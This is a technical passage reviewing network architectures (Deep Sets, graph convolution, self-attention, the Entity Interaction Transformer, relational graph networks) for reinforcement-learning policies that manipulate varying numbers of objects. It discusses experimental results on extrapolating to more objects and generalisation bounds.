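Zhou and colleagues encode each triple with three ordinary layers, apply two graph convolution layers, add up the results and map the sum to an action. They call graph convolution relational because the codes it produces mix information from several entities. But if the layers follow Kipf and Welling's rule on a fully connected graph, the network works much like a Deep Sets network that averages the codes, then processes the average with several nonlinear layers. Such a network can represent an occupied target, but it has no built-in way to compare one particular cube with another.

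### Self-attention

Self-attention does compare entities in pairs. It comes from language processing, where Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used it to build the transformer. Three learned linear maps turn each entity's code into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The network compares the query of entity i with the key of every entity j, converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with these weights:

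wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the exponents from growing too large as d increases.

In the toy scene, attention can identify the cube closest to a given target. Let a cube at position e with target g have the query (2g, −1), the key (e, e²) and the value e. The product of a query and a key is then 2ge − e², which is largest for the cube nearest to g. The red cube's query is (6, −1). Its product with the red key (1, 1) is 5, and with the blue key (3, 9) it is 9. Dividing these products by √2 and converting the results to weights gives 0.06 for red and 0.94 for blue, so the red cube receives the average 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 3 ≈ 2.89. This is close to its target position of 3, which indicates that a cube is there. The blue cube's weights are 0.003 for red and 0.997 for itself, so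 it receives 2.99. This is not close to its target position of 4, which indicates that the target is free.

The next layers can use these results to reduce the red cube's contribution until the blue cube has moved. Training may not produce these particular queries and keys, but the example shows that a single attention layer can detect an occupied target directly. In Deep Sets, ρ has to infer this from sums over all the entities.

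Wagstaff and colleagues use recipes to explain the difference. A network that processes ingredients one by one, as in Deep Sets, can evaluate each of them, but it can detect that garlic and vanilla clash only if later layers recover this from the sum. A network that processes pairs, as in self-attention, can detect the clash directly. However, computation grows with the square of the number of entities in self-attention and only linearly in Deep Sets.

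Zhou and colleagues use two of Vaswani and colleagues' transformer blocks. Each block runs four attention operations in parallel, adds the results to the existing codes, and then applies the same small network to each entity's code. Zhou and colleagues leave out the signal that language models use to mark each word's place in a sentence, so swapping two cubes only swaps their codes. The policy sums the final codes and applies a linear map to get the action, so the whole policy is permutation invariant.

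### Learning the training tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared these three networks with an MLP. In each case they used the same type of network for the policy and the critic. They trained all four with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a form of TD learning in which the critic learns to estimate returns and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. They combined DDPG with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed episodes. If a cube ended up in the wrong place, the algorithm can store the episode as though that place had been the target, and so learn how to get a cube there. The researchers replaced goals in this way with a probability of 80 per cent.

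Training on three cubes took 250 rounds of 800 episodes, each up to 150 steps long, for a total of up to about 30 million steps. The researchers used the sparse reward for a single cube and for tasks with only switches, and the dense reward for the harder tasks. In the hardest tasks, they tried two schedules for reducing random exploration with each type of network, including the MLP, and kept the better one for each.

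With one cube or one switch, all networks learned quickly. With more entities, the three invariant networks learned faster than the MLP, which never reached a useful success rate with three cubes or with any mixture of cubes and switches. Deep Sets and self-attention matched the hand-coordinated oracle on every training task except the one with two cubes and two switches. Graph convolution also had trouble with one cube and one switch. Deep Sets usually learned fastest, although the two relational networks did better with three cubes.

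Network size does not explain the MLP's failure. With three cubes, the MLP policy had about 150,000 parameters and the Deep Sets policy about 140,000. Graph convolution had about 272,000 and self-attention about 800,000. The choice of DDPG does not seem to explain the failure either. In a shorter run with proximal policy optimization, Deep Sets again learned the three-cube task, while the MLP failed to.

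Zhou and colleagues also tested the networks without reinforcement learning. They recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 episodes from the best trained agent for each task, removed the failures, and trained new networks to reproduce the recorded actions. With 5,000 demonstrations of the three-cube task, self-attention succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time and the MLP almost never. Poor exploration or a bad critic cannot explain this gap, because imitation uses neither. The comparison may still favour the invariant networks a little. The MLP had not learned the three-cube task, so the demonstrations must have come from an invariant policy, which another invariant network can probably copy more easily.

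### Three in training, one to six in the test

In the extrapolation tests described earlier, the invariant networks matched or beat the oracle in most cases, and clearly beat it with six switches, possibly because the oracle takes the switches in an arbitrary order, while a learned policy can choose a shorter route.

The reported success rate in extrapolation is 50 times that of the MLP. The ratio is so large mainly because the MLP's scores are close to zero, and with cubes it had not learned the training task. Switches allow a better comparison, because the MLP did learn to flip three. It then did fairly well with one or two switches but failed completely with four or more, as one would expect when the weights for the extra switches had received only zeros in training. The result supports sharing weights between entities, but it does not show how much of the benefit is due to permutation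 invariance, since the MLP lacked both properties.

Self-attention did badly with a single cube or switch, even though this is the easiest task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network came to depend on interactions between several entities during training. With one entity, the attention weight is exactly 1, which never happens with three. Deep Sets did not have this weakness, and in most tests it extrapolated at least as well as the relational networks.

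These tests, however, ran without collisions between cubes. Switching collisions on caused a general drop of about 15 per cent and changed the ranking, with self-attention often doing better than Deep Sets. This fits the structure of the two policies. A policy loses little by adding up separate contributions when cubes cannot block each other. With collisions, the best action for one cube depends on where the others are, and the linear Deep Sets policy cannot represent this.

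The clearest evidence that symmetry is only part of the explanation comes from a comparison of two versions of Deep Sets. Zhou and colleagues replaced the linear ρ with a two-layer network, which did better on the three cubes it was trained on but worse with five or six. Both versions are exactly permutation invariant, so symmetry can't explain the difference. Probably the larger ρ learned to use features of the total that hold for three cubes but change when more are added, whereas the linear version has to treat each cube separately. If so, the good results with six cubes depend partly on the linear version's built-in assumption that cubes contribute independently, which happened to suit a task without collisions.

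Haramati and colleagues found in 2026 that networks with a separate code for each entity generalise to new numbers of entities, but that success falls as objects are added. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, report that published methods that learn the manipulation itself have extrapolated to at most six objects. They argue that each added object makes the input unfamiliar to a policy that reads all objects at once. Their method chooses one cube at a time and passes only that cube to a skill trained on a single object, while a second network adjusts the skill's inputs and actions to avoid neighbouring cubes. Trained on at most nine cubes, it extrapolated to as many as thirty on one type of robot. A transformer that read all entities at once, with the same training budget, failed even within the range of numbers it had trained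 on. This result is evidence against the idea that symmetry is most of what extrapolation requires, at least for larger numbers of objects.

### Pushing, stacking and switches

The cleaner of the two stitching tests was pushing followed by stacking. Self-attention and graph convolution each succeeded in more than 60 per cent of episodes, about as often as the oracle, while the MLP succeeded in 5 per cent. On each of the two training tasks, the MLP had a success rate above 35 per cent. If its two skills had succeeded independently at that rate, it would have scored about 12 per cent (0.35 × 0.35), so its weakness in the separate skills does not fully explain the low score.

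Zhou and colleagues were surprised by the result for the relational networks, because the test requires the two skills in a particular order that no training episode demonstrates. However, a network could produce this order without representing it. If a cube whose target is on the table always influences the action more than a cube whose target is in the air, the arm will push first and stack second. A test in which the correct order varies with the scene would show whether the network does more than apply this fixed priority.

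A larger ρ improved stitching but made extrapolation worse, so no version of Deep Sets was best at both. The larger network did about as well as the smaller one on the two training tasks, but better on their combination. Like self-attention and graph convolution, it has nonlinear layers after information from the two cubes is combined, so the influence of one cube can depend on the state of the other. This probably helps with stacking, where the position of the lower cube matters for the upper one.

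Results were weaker on the test with two cubes and two switches. Deep Sets and self-attention had moderate success but stayed below the oracle, and graph convolution struggled with the switches. Much of the difficulty arose before any stitching was necessary. When Zhou and colleagues trained Deep Sets on two switches alone, it succeeded every time, but its success with the switches fell to 48 per cent when it also had to learn to push two cubes. The researchers conclude that better methods for training on several tasks at once could also improve stitching. That may not be enough, because Deep Sets and self-attention also fell short of the oracle when they trained directly on the task with all four objects.

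### Goals that involve more than one entity

Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) applied Deep Sets to reinforcement learning in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, two years before the first version of Zhou and colleagues' paper. Their agent follows written instructions such as "grasp red cat" in a two-dimensional simulated world. Its policy converts the instruction into a list of weights, multiplies each object's features by these weights, applies the same network to every object, adds the results and maps the sum to an action. It learned better than two networks that received all objects in one long vector, and also did better on instructions held out from training.

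Karch and colleagues trained this policy in scenes with three objects and then added more. Its success remained reasonable with up to ten objects on instructions from the training set, but dropped quickly with added objects on held-out instructions. Ten objects in this world are also easier to handle than ten cubes on a robot's table. Each instruction concerns one object, or an object and the food or water that makes it grow, so the other objects are only distractions, whereas every cube added to the cube tasks means more work.

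The instructions also show a limit of the Entity-Factored MDP, which requires a separate sub-goal for each entity. Many everyday goals are about relations, such as "put this block on top of that one". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone first has to convert such a goal into a target for each block. The conversion is easy, but it narrows the task. A request to stack three cubes anywhere on the table, in any order, allows 3! = 6 towers at every possible location, but the policy receives only one of them as its goal. If another object is standing at the chosen spot, the arm has to clear it away, even though a tower a few centimetres to the side would have satisfied the request.

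Karch and colleagues tried a different solution, in which the agent learns its own reward function, a network that predicts whether the scene fulfils the instruction. The basic version checks each object separately and reports success if any object qualifies. For relational instructions such as "grasp any right of dog thing", they applied the network to every pair of objects, which makes six pairs for four objects. It recognised success reliably, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) of 0.92 on training instructions about two objects and 0.97 on held-out ones, though only two instructions were held out. This experiment tested only the reward function, not whether a policy could learn to carry out such instructions.

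## The case for attention between entities

A network can ignore the order of the cubes and still treat each cube as if it were alone on the table. A second view is that this symmetry is not enough when entities block or depend on one another, because the best way to move one cube then depends on where the others are and where they have to go. On this view, the network should compare entities in pairs. Zhou and colleagues' results give this view some support, since self-attention often did better than Deep Sets once cubes could collide.

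Self-attention might extrapolate to more entities because it computes the weights for every pair with the same query and key maps, whether there are three cubes (3 pairs) or six (15 pairs). If an agent has learned from three cubes that a cube standing on another cube's target must move first, it may be able to apply that rule to a pair that includes a sixth cube.

### Keys, locks and towers

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on a puzzle called Box-World. The agent moves around a 12 × 12 pixel room containing keys and locked boxes. A key opens a box whose lock has the same colour, and the box holds another key or, at the end of the chain, a gem. Each key works only once and some boxes lead to dead ends, so opening the wrong box can make the puzzle unsolvable.

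The agent's network first turns the picture into a grid of codes, one for each location, and adds the location's coordinates to each code. Every location counts as an entity, so the network needs no labels for keys or boxes. Self-attention then compares all locations with each other, however far apart they are. A comparison agent instead had extra convolution layers, each of which combines only neighbouring locations.

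Both agents trained on puzzles with one to four boxes on the path to the gem. The agent with attention solved more than 98 per cent of these, and the comparison agent fewer than 75 per cent. Without further training, the agent with attention solved more than 88 per cent of puzzles with paths of 6, 8 and 10 boxes, while the comparison agent solved 5 per cent of those with 6 boxes and none of the longer ones. On pairs of keys and locks that had appeared only on dead ends in training, the agent with attention solved 97 per cent of puzzles and the comparison agent 13 per cent.

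Convolution also applies the same weights everywhere, so shared weights alone cannot explain the gap. The attention weights suggest that learned links between related entities may explain it. In one of the parallel attention operations, most of each key's attention weight went to the locks it could open. This held even when Zambaldi and colleagues replaced the colours with arbitrary codes, so that a key no longer resembled its lock.

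However, the test extends the chain of steps more than the number of objects. In one version, a training puzzle could have up to four dead-end branches of three boxes each, so it could already contain 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 boxes.

*Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jabri and colleagues, 2019) used a similar network to stack blocks with a simulated Fetch arm. Each block is a node in a graph and sends a message to every other block. Each block then averages the messages it receives, using attention weights. After three rounds of this, the network combines the codes for all the blocks and chooses an action.

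The agent learned through a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. It began by placing one block, went on to two, and then built towers that grew by one block each time it mastered the current height. After 30 million steps, it succeeded with six blocks 75 per cent of the time. The best earlier method, which used human demonstrations, had reached 32 per cent after 2.3 billion steps. The curriculum was as important as the network. The same network failed when it had to stack six blocks from the start or when the number varied at random between one and six, and an MLP also failed.

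Without further training, an agent that had learned to stack N blocks could also stack N + 1, but success dropped sharply beyond that. Li and colleagues suggest this is because taller towers are harder to keep stable, and the agent did extrapolate further when it could spread the blocks over several towers. Training with more blocks did not always help, since an agent trained on towers of four did better on pyramids of five and six blocks than one trained on towers of six, perhaps because the second agent had become too used to placing blocks directly on top of each other.

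### One object at a time

An alternative approach avoids most of these comparisons by giving the policy one sub-goal at a time. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) does this with a method called SMORL. An image model splits the camera picture into objects, each with one code for its appearance and another for its position and size. During training, the agent picks an object it can see, chooses a random target position for it, and computes its own reward from the object's distance to the target.

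SMORL also uses attention, but mainly to find the right object. It computes a query from the current sub-goal and keys from the objects on the table, so the object that resembles the goal can receive most of the weight. Other queries do not depend on the goal and can pick up other information, such as the position of the arm. At test time, the agent splits the goal image into sub-goals and works through them in turn, repeating until every object is in place.

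The advantage is that the agent only has to learn to move one object. Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared SMORL with a plain network, giving both the exact positions of the objects. The two did about equally well with two objects. With three or four, the plain network failed to rearrange any of them, while SMORL still could. SMORL also passed the only test that changed the number of objects, which reduced it from two to one.

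The method assumes that the sub-goals are independent. Zadaianchuk and colleagues acknowledge this and propose modelling the interactions between objects as a next step.

### From pictures to particles

In 2024, Haramati and colleagues introduced the Entity Interaction Transformer (EIT), which processes all objects and sub-goals at once. It works from images, so they first use Deep Latent Particles, a model that Daniel and Tamar published in 2022, to turn each image into a set of entities.

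The model describes a picture with a fixed number of particles, here 24. Each particle has ten numbers: two for its position in the picture, two for its width and height, one for depth, one for transparency and four for the appearance of the area around it. The 24 particles therefore reduce the 49,152 colour values of a 128 by 128 picture to 240 numbers. During training, a decoder draws a small patch for each particle and places the patches at their positions. The result is compared with the original picture, so nobody has to label the objects. Haramati and colleagues trained the model on 600,000 pictures from two cameras while the arm moved at random.

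A particle need not correspond to exactly one object, and unneeded particles become transparent. The particles also have no fixed order, so the seventh may lie on the red cube in one picture and on the gripper in the next. This makes the symmetry from the previous section necessary in practice.

The image model can easily limit what the policy learns. When Haramati and colleagues replaced the particles with Slot Attention, another unsupervised method, the agent learned to move one cube but almost never succeeded with two. Slot Attention often put both cubes into a single code, so the agent could infer only one position for the pair and learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their targets. Deep Latent Particles also made errors, encoding unfamiliar colours as the nearest familiar one, for example orange as yellow, which can make two cubes indistinguishable.

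### The Entity Interaction Transformer

With two cameras, the EIT receives 48 particles for the current scene and 48 for the goal, each with a learned mark for its camera. It processes them in five steps:

1. A self-attention layer compares the particles of the current scene, so the code for a cube can take in the positions of the gripper and of nearby cubes.
2. A cross-attention layer brings in the goal. The queries come from the current particles, and the keys and values come from the goal particles. A particle on the red cube can give most weight to goal particles that look red, and so obtain the red cube's target.
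3. A second self-attention layer compares the current particles again. Their codes can now include targets, so this layer can detect that the blue cube is standing where the red one has to go.
4. An aggregation layer uses one learned query to form a weighted average of all the codes. The result is a single vector that does not depend on the order of the particles.
5. An MLP turns this vector into an action for the policy, or into a value for the critic.

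The cross-attention step is the main difference from the transformer in Zhou and colleagues' work. Each input to that transformer already combined a cube with its own sub-goal, which is easy when the simulator supplies both. With images, the agent is not told which particle in the goal image corresponds to which particle in the current one, and a cube may be hidden from one of the cameras. The EIT therefore has to learn the matching from the reward.

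The critic also takes the action as input. Haramati and colleagues convert the action into a vector of the same length as a particle's and add it to the set as an extra entity. The attention layers can then relate a push to each cube separately. When they instead added the action after the last attention layer, the agent learned more slowly from exact positions and did not learn from images within the same number of steps.

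They trained both networks with TD3, a TD learning algorithm related to DDPG, and with hindsight experience replay.

### Where one object at a time fails

Haramati and colleagues rebuilt SMORL and compared it with the EIT. They trained both methods on the ordinary task with the number of cubes shown in the table. For Adjacent-Goals, where the three targets touch, they used the agents from the ordinary three-cube task without retraining.

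| Method and input | Two cubes | Three cubes | Adjacent-Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIT, exact positions | 99.1% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| SMORL, exact positions | 98.0% | 93.2% | 71.6% |
| EIT, images | 96.8% | 91.9% | 71.0% |

On the ordinary tasks, SMORL performed almost as well as the EIT and needed less training. With adjacent targets, SMORL's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points, while that of the EIT with exact positions hardly changed. The success rate of the EIT with images fell almost as much as SMORL's, perhaps because it could not locate touching cubes precisely enough. SMORL's drop is probably due to its training, in which the reward depended on a single cube, so the policy was not penalised for knocking other cubes aside. At test time, the policy receives one target at a time, so even if it detects a neighbouring cube, it cannot determine whether that cube is already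 at its target.

Ordered-Push is even harder for SMORL, because the choice of the first cube depends on both targets. An EIT agent given only images clearly outperformed a SMORL agent given exact positions on this task. On Adjacent-Goals, the two agents performed about equally well, as the table shows.

SMORL kept an advantage over the EIT only with two cubes and a training reward that also came from images instead of the cubes' true positions. It succeeded in 83.8 per cent of episodes, against 76.5 per cent for the EIT. With three cubes and the same kind of reward, SMORL succeeded in 50.9 per cent and the EIT in 58.0 per cent. Haramati and colleagues attribute the EIT's losses to hidden cubes and noise in the particles. A reward for the whole scene is wrong if any cube is hidden, whereas SMORL's reward depends on only one cube.

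These comparisons show that a policy should have access to all the sub-goals when objects interfere. They are weaker evidence on whether it has to compare pairs of entities, because the other methods compared were SMORL and plain networks. A Deep Sets network with a large ρ would also have received every sub-goal, and might have recovered some of the same information from its sum. Transformers are also not always the best way to model interactions. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers when one object affects another, reports that transformers did worse than graph networks or PointNet, a relative of Deep Sets, on artificial systems with random dependencies.

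A method that works on one object at a time can also succeed if another part of the system handles the neighbouring objects. The method of Mattes and colleagues, which extrapolated to thirty cubes, uses a second network for this. That may be enough for crowded tables, but it is less clear that it would solve Ordered-Push, where the difficulty is choosing the right cube to begin with.

### More cubes than in training

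In the extrapolation test described earlier, the EIT trained on images of three cubes, and its success rate fell from 83.8 per cent with three cubes to 39.8 per cent with six. The version with exact positions could not have taken the same test, because it identified each cube by a code with one place per cube, which left no place for a fourth. With images, the number of particles is always the same, and extra cubes mean that fewer of them are transparent. The network can therefore process any scene, so the test measures only how well it acts in unfamiliar ones.

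The EIT's performance depends strongly on the training scenes. Haramati and colleagues also trained it on one cube and on two, and measured how far the worst-placed cube ended up from its target. The next table shows the effect of one additional cube, in the simulator's units of distance. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Cubes in training | Distance with the same number | Distance with one more | Increase |
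|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.256 | 15 times |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 3.8 times |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.051 | 1.5 times |

All three agents have the same network, so attention by itself does not produce extrapolation. Training with one cube never requires the agent to relate cubes to each other, so it doesn't teach the agent sensible attention weights between them. Haramati and colleagues think training with a third cube helps because the agent meets more situations in which cubes get in each other's way.

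Their most striking example is cube sorting, where an agent trained on three cubes gathers twelve around the targets of the matching colours. It also sorted cubes in colours that were absent from its reinforcement learning. The evidence is pictures and videos rather than a success rate, and the task is easier than placing twelve cubes individually, because four cubes of the same colour are interchangeable and only have to end up around their target, since they cannot all stand on it.

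### A bound on the error

Haramati and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect some extrapolation. They consider a Q-function that is accurate for up to M objects, and ask how wrong it can be for M + k objects. They say that a class of functions generalises compositionally if this error grows at most linearly with k.

Their theorem assumes that the optimal Q-function has the form of a single attention layer followed by an average:

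Q*(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v*(sⱼ, a)

wᵢⱼ = α*(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) / Σₗ α*(sᵢ, sₗ, a)

Here sᵢ is the state of object i, which can include its sub-goal. The function v* assigns a value to each object separately, and the positive function α* determines how much object j matters to object i. Both functions must be the same for every N, which is a strong form of the earlier assumption that a task follows one rule at every size.

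The learned Q-function, Q̂, must have the same form. Suppose that for every number of objects from 1 to M, its values are within ε of the optimal ones and its attention weights are within δ of the optimal weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

|Q̂ − Q*| ≤ 3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) δ / (1 − γ)

for M + k objects, provided that k is at most M − 1.

For an agent trained on up to three objects and tested on five, M = 3 and k = 2. If γ = 0.98, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first term is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The second term is 17 × 50 × 0.001 = 0.85, where 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and 50 = 1/(1 − γ). The error is therefore at most 0.88. The largest possible value is 50, the return from a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the error is below 2 per cent of the full range.

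An error of 0.88 may still be too large, because a policy chooses between actions by comparing their values. In this setting, wasting one step and then acting optimally lowers the value by at most 1, so an error of 0.88 in either direction could make a useless action look better than a good one. The theorem does not imply that this will happen, but it does not rule it out.

The limit on k comes from the proof, which splits the objects into two groups. For a given object i, one group contains M objects and the other contains the k new objects and object i. The assumptions apply to each group only if it has at most M members, so k + 1 can be at most M. With three objects in training, the guarantee covers at most five. The test with six cubes has k = 3 and the sorting task with twelve has k = 9, so the theorem covers neither. An agent would have to be accurate on up to four cubes for the theorem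 to cover six, and on up to seven for it to cover twelve.

Nearly all of the 0.88 comes from δ, which nobody can measure, since the optimal attention weights are unknown. Haramati and colleagues therefore prove a second version that needs only ε. It assumes that v* differs by at least some constant λ between any two objects in a scene, so that wrong weights would show up as wrong values. The bound becomes

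|Q̂ − Q*| ≤ (12(M + k) / (λ(1 − γ)) + 8 / (λ(1 − γ)) + 3) ε

With the same numbers as before, this bound is 34/λ + 0.03. The smallest gap between five values from 0 to 50 is at most 12.5, so the bound is at least 2.75. If λ is 1, the bound is about 34, which is weak when no value can exceed 50. Two cubes in similar positions relative to the gripper and their targets could easily have values less than 1 apart.

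The theorem does not favour attention over Deep Sets, because the same work proves that the error stays below ε for any number of objects if both the optimal and the learned Q-function are plain averages of one value per object. The argument for attention is that it can represent more tasks, including those where one object affects how much another matters, while the error still grows only linearly. The EIT itself has several attention layers and a final MLP, so it does not have the form the theorem assumes.

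Another example in the proof shows why the form is important. A function that works like attention but adds up only the two objects with the lowest values is permutation invariant and correct on every scene with one or two objects, but wrong with three. With equal weights and values of 1 and 2, it gives the correct average, 1.5. With values of 1, 2 and 3, it gives (1 + 2)/3 = 1 instead of 2.

Haramati and colleagues note that their agent's average return fell roughly linearly as they added cubes, as the theorem would suggest. This is weak evidence for the theorem, which concerns errors in the Q-function rather than returns. Many other causes could also produce a nearly straight line through a few points.

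### Learning from recordings

The EIT learned by trial and error in a simulator. Later work has trained the same structure on recordings instead, and found that attention alone does not work well in that setting. *EC-Diffuser* (Qi, Haramati and colleagues, 2024) trained the EIT to imitate demonstrations of cube pushing. The EIT succeeded 89.0 per cent of the time with one cube, but only 14.6 per cent with two and 14.1 per cent with three.

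They blame the variety of the demonstrations. Three cubes can go to their targets in 3! = 6 orders, so different demonstrations may show different actions in similar scenes. If half the demonstrations begin with a cube on the left and half with a cube on the right, a network that outputs a single action tends to average the two actions and move the arm between the cubes.

EC-Diffuser replaces the single prediction with diffusion, a method common in image generation. During training, a transformer learns to estimate random noise added to recorded actions and to the particles of future scenes. To choose an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the current scene and the goal as fixed inputs. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, so the model can commit to the left cube or the right one. The arm carries out the first action, then the model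 plans again.

With three cubes, EC-Diffuser succeeded in 89.4 per cent of episodes. A version that generated only actions, without future particles, succeeded in 52.9 per cent, and its results varied widely between training runs. Qi and colleagues suggest that predicting where the objects will be acts as a kind of planning and forces the network to keep track of every object.

They then trained the model on three cubes with varying colours and tested it on up to six. The share of cubes it put in place fell from 88.6 per cent with three cubes to 71.1 per cent with six. In the comparable test, the share for the EIT with reinforcement learning fell from 94.2 to 82.6 per cent. If the placements were independent and equally likely to succeed, the model would put all six cubes in place in only about 13 per cent of episodes (0.711⁶).

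On T-shaped blocks, which the arm has to turn to the right angle, performance was weak with three blocks but extrapolated well to four. The average error with three was about 0.8 radians, or 47 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random angles. Adding a fourth block increased it only to about 0.95 radians.

In 2026, Haramati and colleagues tested both methods on PPP-Cube, where the arm must also lift cubes and the recordings show varied interactions rather than direct routes to a goal. They trained the EIT with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a TD method for fixed datasets. All agents trained on three cubes.

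| Method and input | Three cubes | Six cubes |
|---|---|---|
| EIT with IQL, exact positions | 51.5% | 10.5% |
| EC-Diffuser, exact positions | 44.8% | 8.8% |
| EIT with IQL, images | 25.0% | 1.5% |
| EC-Diffuser, images | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Plain networks trained with IQL reached 34.3 per cent on three cubes with exact positions and never succeeded from images. Separate codes for each entity therefore helped most where the agent had to find the objects in images, although the plain network also used a different image model. Even with exact positions, the EIT's success rate fell by four fifths between three and six cubes. Its low score on the training task suggests that much of the difficulty comes from learning accurate values over long tasks, and adding a model that proposes waypoints did improve its performance considerably.

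Two papers from 2026 extend the particle representation. *Latent Particle World Models* combines an improved version of the particles with a model that predicts how each one will move. *3D-DLP* places particles in three-dimensional space and feeds them to an adapted EC-Diffuser for tasks such as stacking and threading. It uses at most 40 particles, so self-attention compares at most 40² = 1,600 pairs. A grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells covering the same space would produce almost 69 billion pairs. Each 3D-DLP policy learns only one task, so the experiments do not test new combinations of skills.

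*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compared object codes with ordinary image codes on answering questions about pictures, rather than on control tasks. Object codes did better on the harder combinations and when data or computation was limited. On easier combinations, ordinary codes could match and sometimes beat them, but usually only with large and varied training data and a bigger network to read the codes.

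## The case for policies over logical relations

Researchers in automated planning, which computes sequences of actions from a formal description of a task, set a stricter standard than the experiments with cubes. They want a policy trained on small examples to solve every task of the same kind, with any number of objects. They describe a scene by its objects and the relations between them, such as "A is on B". Their main argument is that relations keep their meaning as a scene grows, so "A is on B" means the same thing in a tower of three blocks as in a tower of fifty.

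The idea goes back at least to 2001, when Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens described relational reinforcement learning, which adds elements of symbolic logic to reinforcement learning. Some policies in this tradition are lists of readable logical rules. Most recent work uses graph networks, which are easier to train but harder to interpret.

### Objects, atoms and domains

The standard example is Blocksworld, where a gripper moves blocks one at a time between a table and the tops of towers. A predicate is a property or relation, such as "on" or "clear" (nothing is on top), and an atom applies a predicate to particular objects, as in on(A, B). A state is the set of atoms that are currently true. If A is on B, B is on C and nothing is on A, the state includes on(A, B), on(B, C) and clear(A).

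The predicates and the rules for the actions make up the domain. An instance of the domain adds the blocks, a starting state and a goal, which is another set of atoms. Goals can therefore be relations between entities, which the Entity-Factored MDP does not allow. But the state contains no positions or velocities, and in most of these domains actions never fail.

### A rule for towers of any height

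A general policy solves every instance of a domain. It cannot map states to named actions, because an action such as "pick up G" does not exist in an instance with only blocks A to F. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) instead treats a policy as a way to sort transitions between states into good and bad. The policy solves every instance if every non-goal state has a good transition and no sequence of good transitions loops or reaches a dead end.

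Suppose the goal is to clear block X, which stands somewhere in a tower. Let n be the number of blocks above X. Two kinds of transition are good:

- If the gripper is empty, it picks up the top block of X's tower, so n falls by one.
- If the gripper is holding a block, it puts the block on the table, so n stays the same.

With three blocks above X and an empty gripper, the policy clears X in five actions by picking up and putting down the first two blocks, then picking up the third. With n blocks it takes 2n − 1 actions, so 100 blocks take 199. A good transition is always available until X is clear, and n falls at least once in every two steps, so the policy cannot loop. This proves that the policy works for towers of every height, which testing a finite number of towers could not do.

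A similar rule solves every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. It wastes moves when some blocks are already in place, but a general policy does not have to be optimal.

Such rules can be short because they ignore most differences between states. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two grippers carries n balls from one room to another. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues show in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024) that only three facts matter: how many balls remain in the first room, how many the robot is holding, and which room it is in. That leaves 6n situations. For 50 balls, this is 300, compared with 2⁵¹ states even when counting only those with empty grippers.

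Symbolic methods can find such rules by search and often prove them correct, but they have to consider every state of the training instances. Neural networks avoid this search, but their policies come without a proof, so the evidence that they generalise comes from tests on larger instances.

### Messages along atoms

The relational graph network gives every object a code, which is the same for all objects at the start. In each layer, every true atom sends a message to each of its objects. For an atom q = p(o₁, …, oₘ), a small network Mₚ computes the messages from the codes of the m objects. Each object combines the messages it receives, for example by taking the maximum of each entry, and a second small network U updates its code:

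(m_{q,o₁}, …, m_{q,oₘ}) = Mₚ(f(o₁), …, f(oₘ))

f′(o) = U(f(o), max over all atoms q containing o of m_{q,o})

Goals enter as additional atoms with their own predicates. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to clear C. In the first layer, the goal atom sends C a message marking it as the target. In the second layer, on(B, C) passes this information to B, and in the third, on(A, B) passes it to A. A's code can now show that A is above the target and has nothing on top of it, so A is the block to pick up.

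The network needs one Mₚ for each predicate and one U. Their size depends on the domain's predicates, so the same weights can process 3 or 50 blocks. The network sends messages only between objects that share an atom, whereas the graph convolution that Zhou and colleagues used on cubes connects every pair. A tower of 50 blocks has 49 "on" atoms, but self-attention would compare 50² = 2,500 pairs.

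Network depth is still a limit, because information travels only one atom per layer. With 30 layers, the mark on the target travels at most 29 blocks up the tower.

To choose a move, Ståhlberg and colleagues compute the object codes for the current state and each possible next state. Another network compares each next state's codes with the current state's, adds up the results over all objects and gives each next state a probability.

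### Results on ten kinds of task

Ståhlberg and colleagues trained a separate network for each domain with an actor-critic method. The critic uses temporal-difference learning to estimate how many steps remain, and the policy shifts towards transitions that reduce this number. The standard version samples one next state at a time, while the "all-actions" version averages over all possible next states. They sampled training states at random from small instances whose states they had listed in full.

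The table shows the share of test instances solved within 10,000 steps. The policy always took its most probable move but could not return to a state it had already visited.

| Domain | Training instances | Test instances | Standard | All-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks, several towers | small | up to 20 blocks | 100% | 100% |
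| Gripper | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 80% | 100% |
| Miconic (a lift) | up to 8 floors, 5 passengers | up to 59 floors, 29 passengers | 97% | 100% |
| Visitall (visit grid cells) | up to 3 × 3 cells | 4 × 4 to 10 × 10 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Delivery (carry packages) | smaller | larger | 96% | 100% |
| Reward (collect items in a grid) | 3–10 cells wide | 15–25 cells wide | 40% | 80% |
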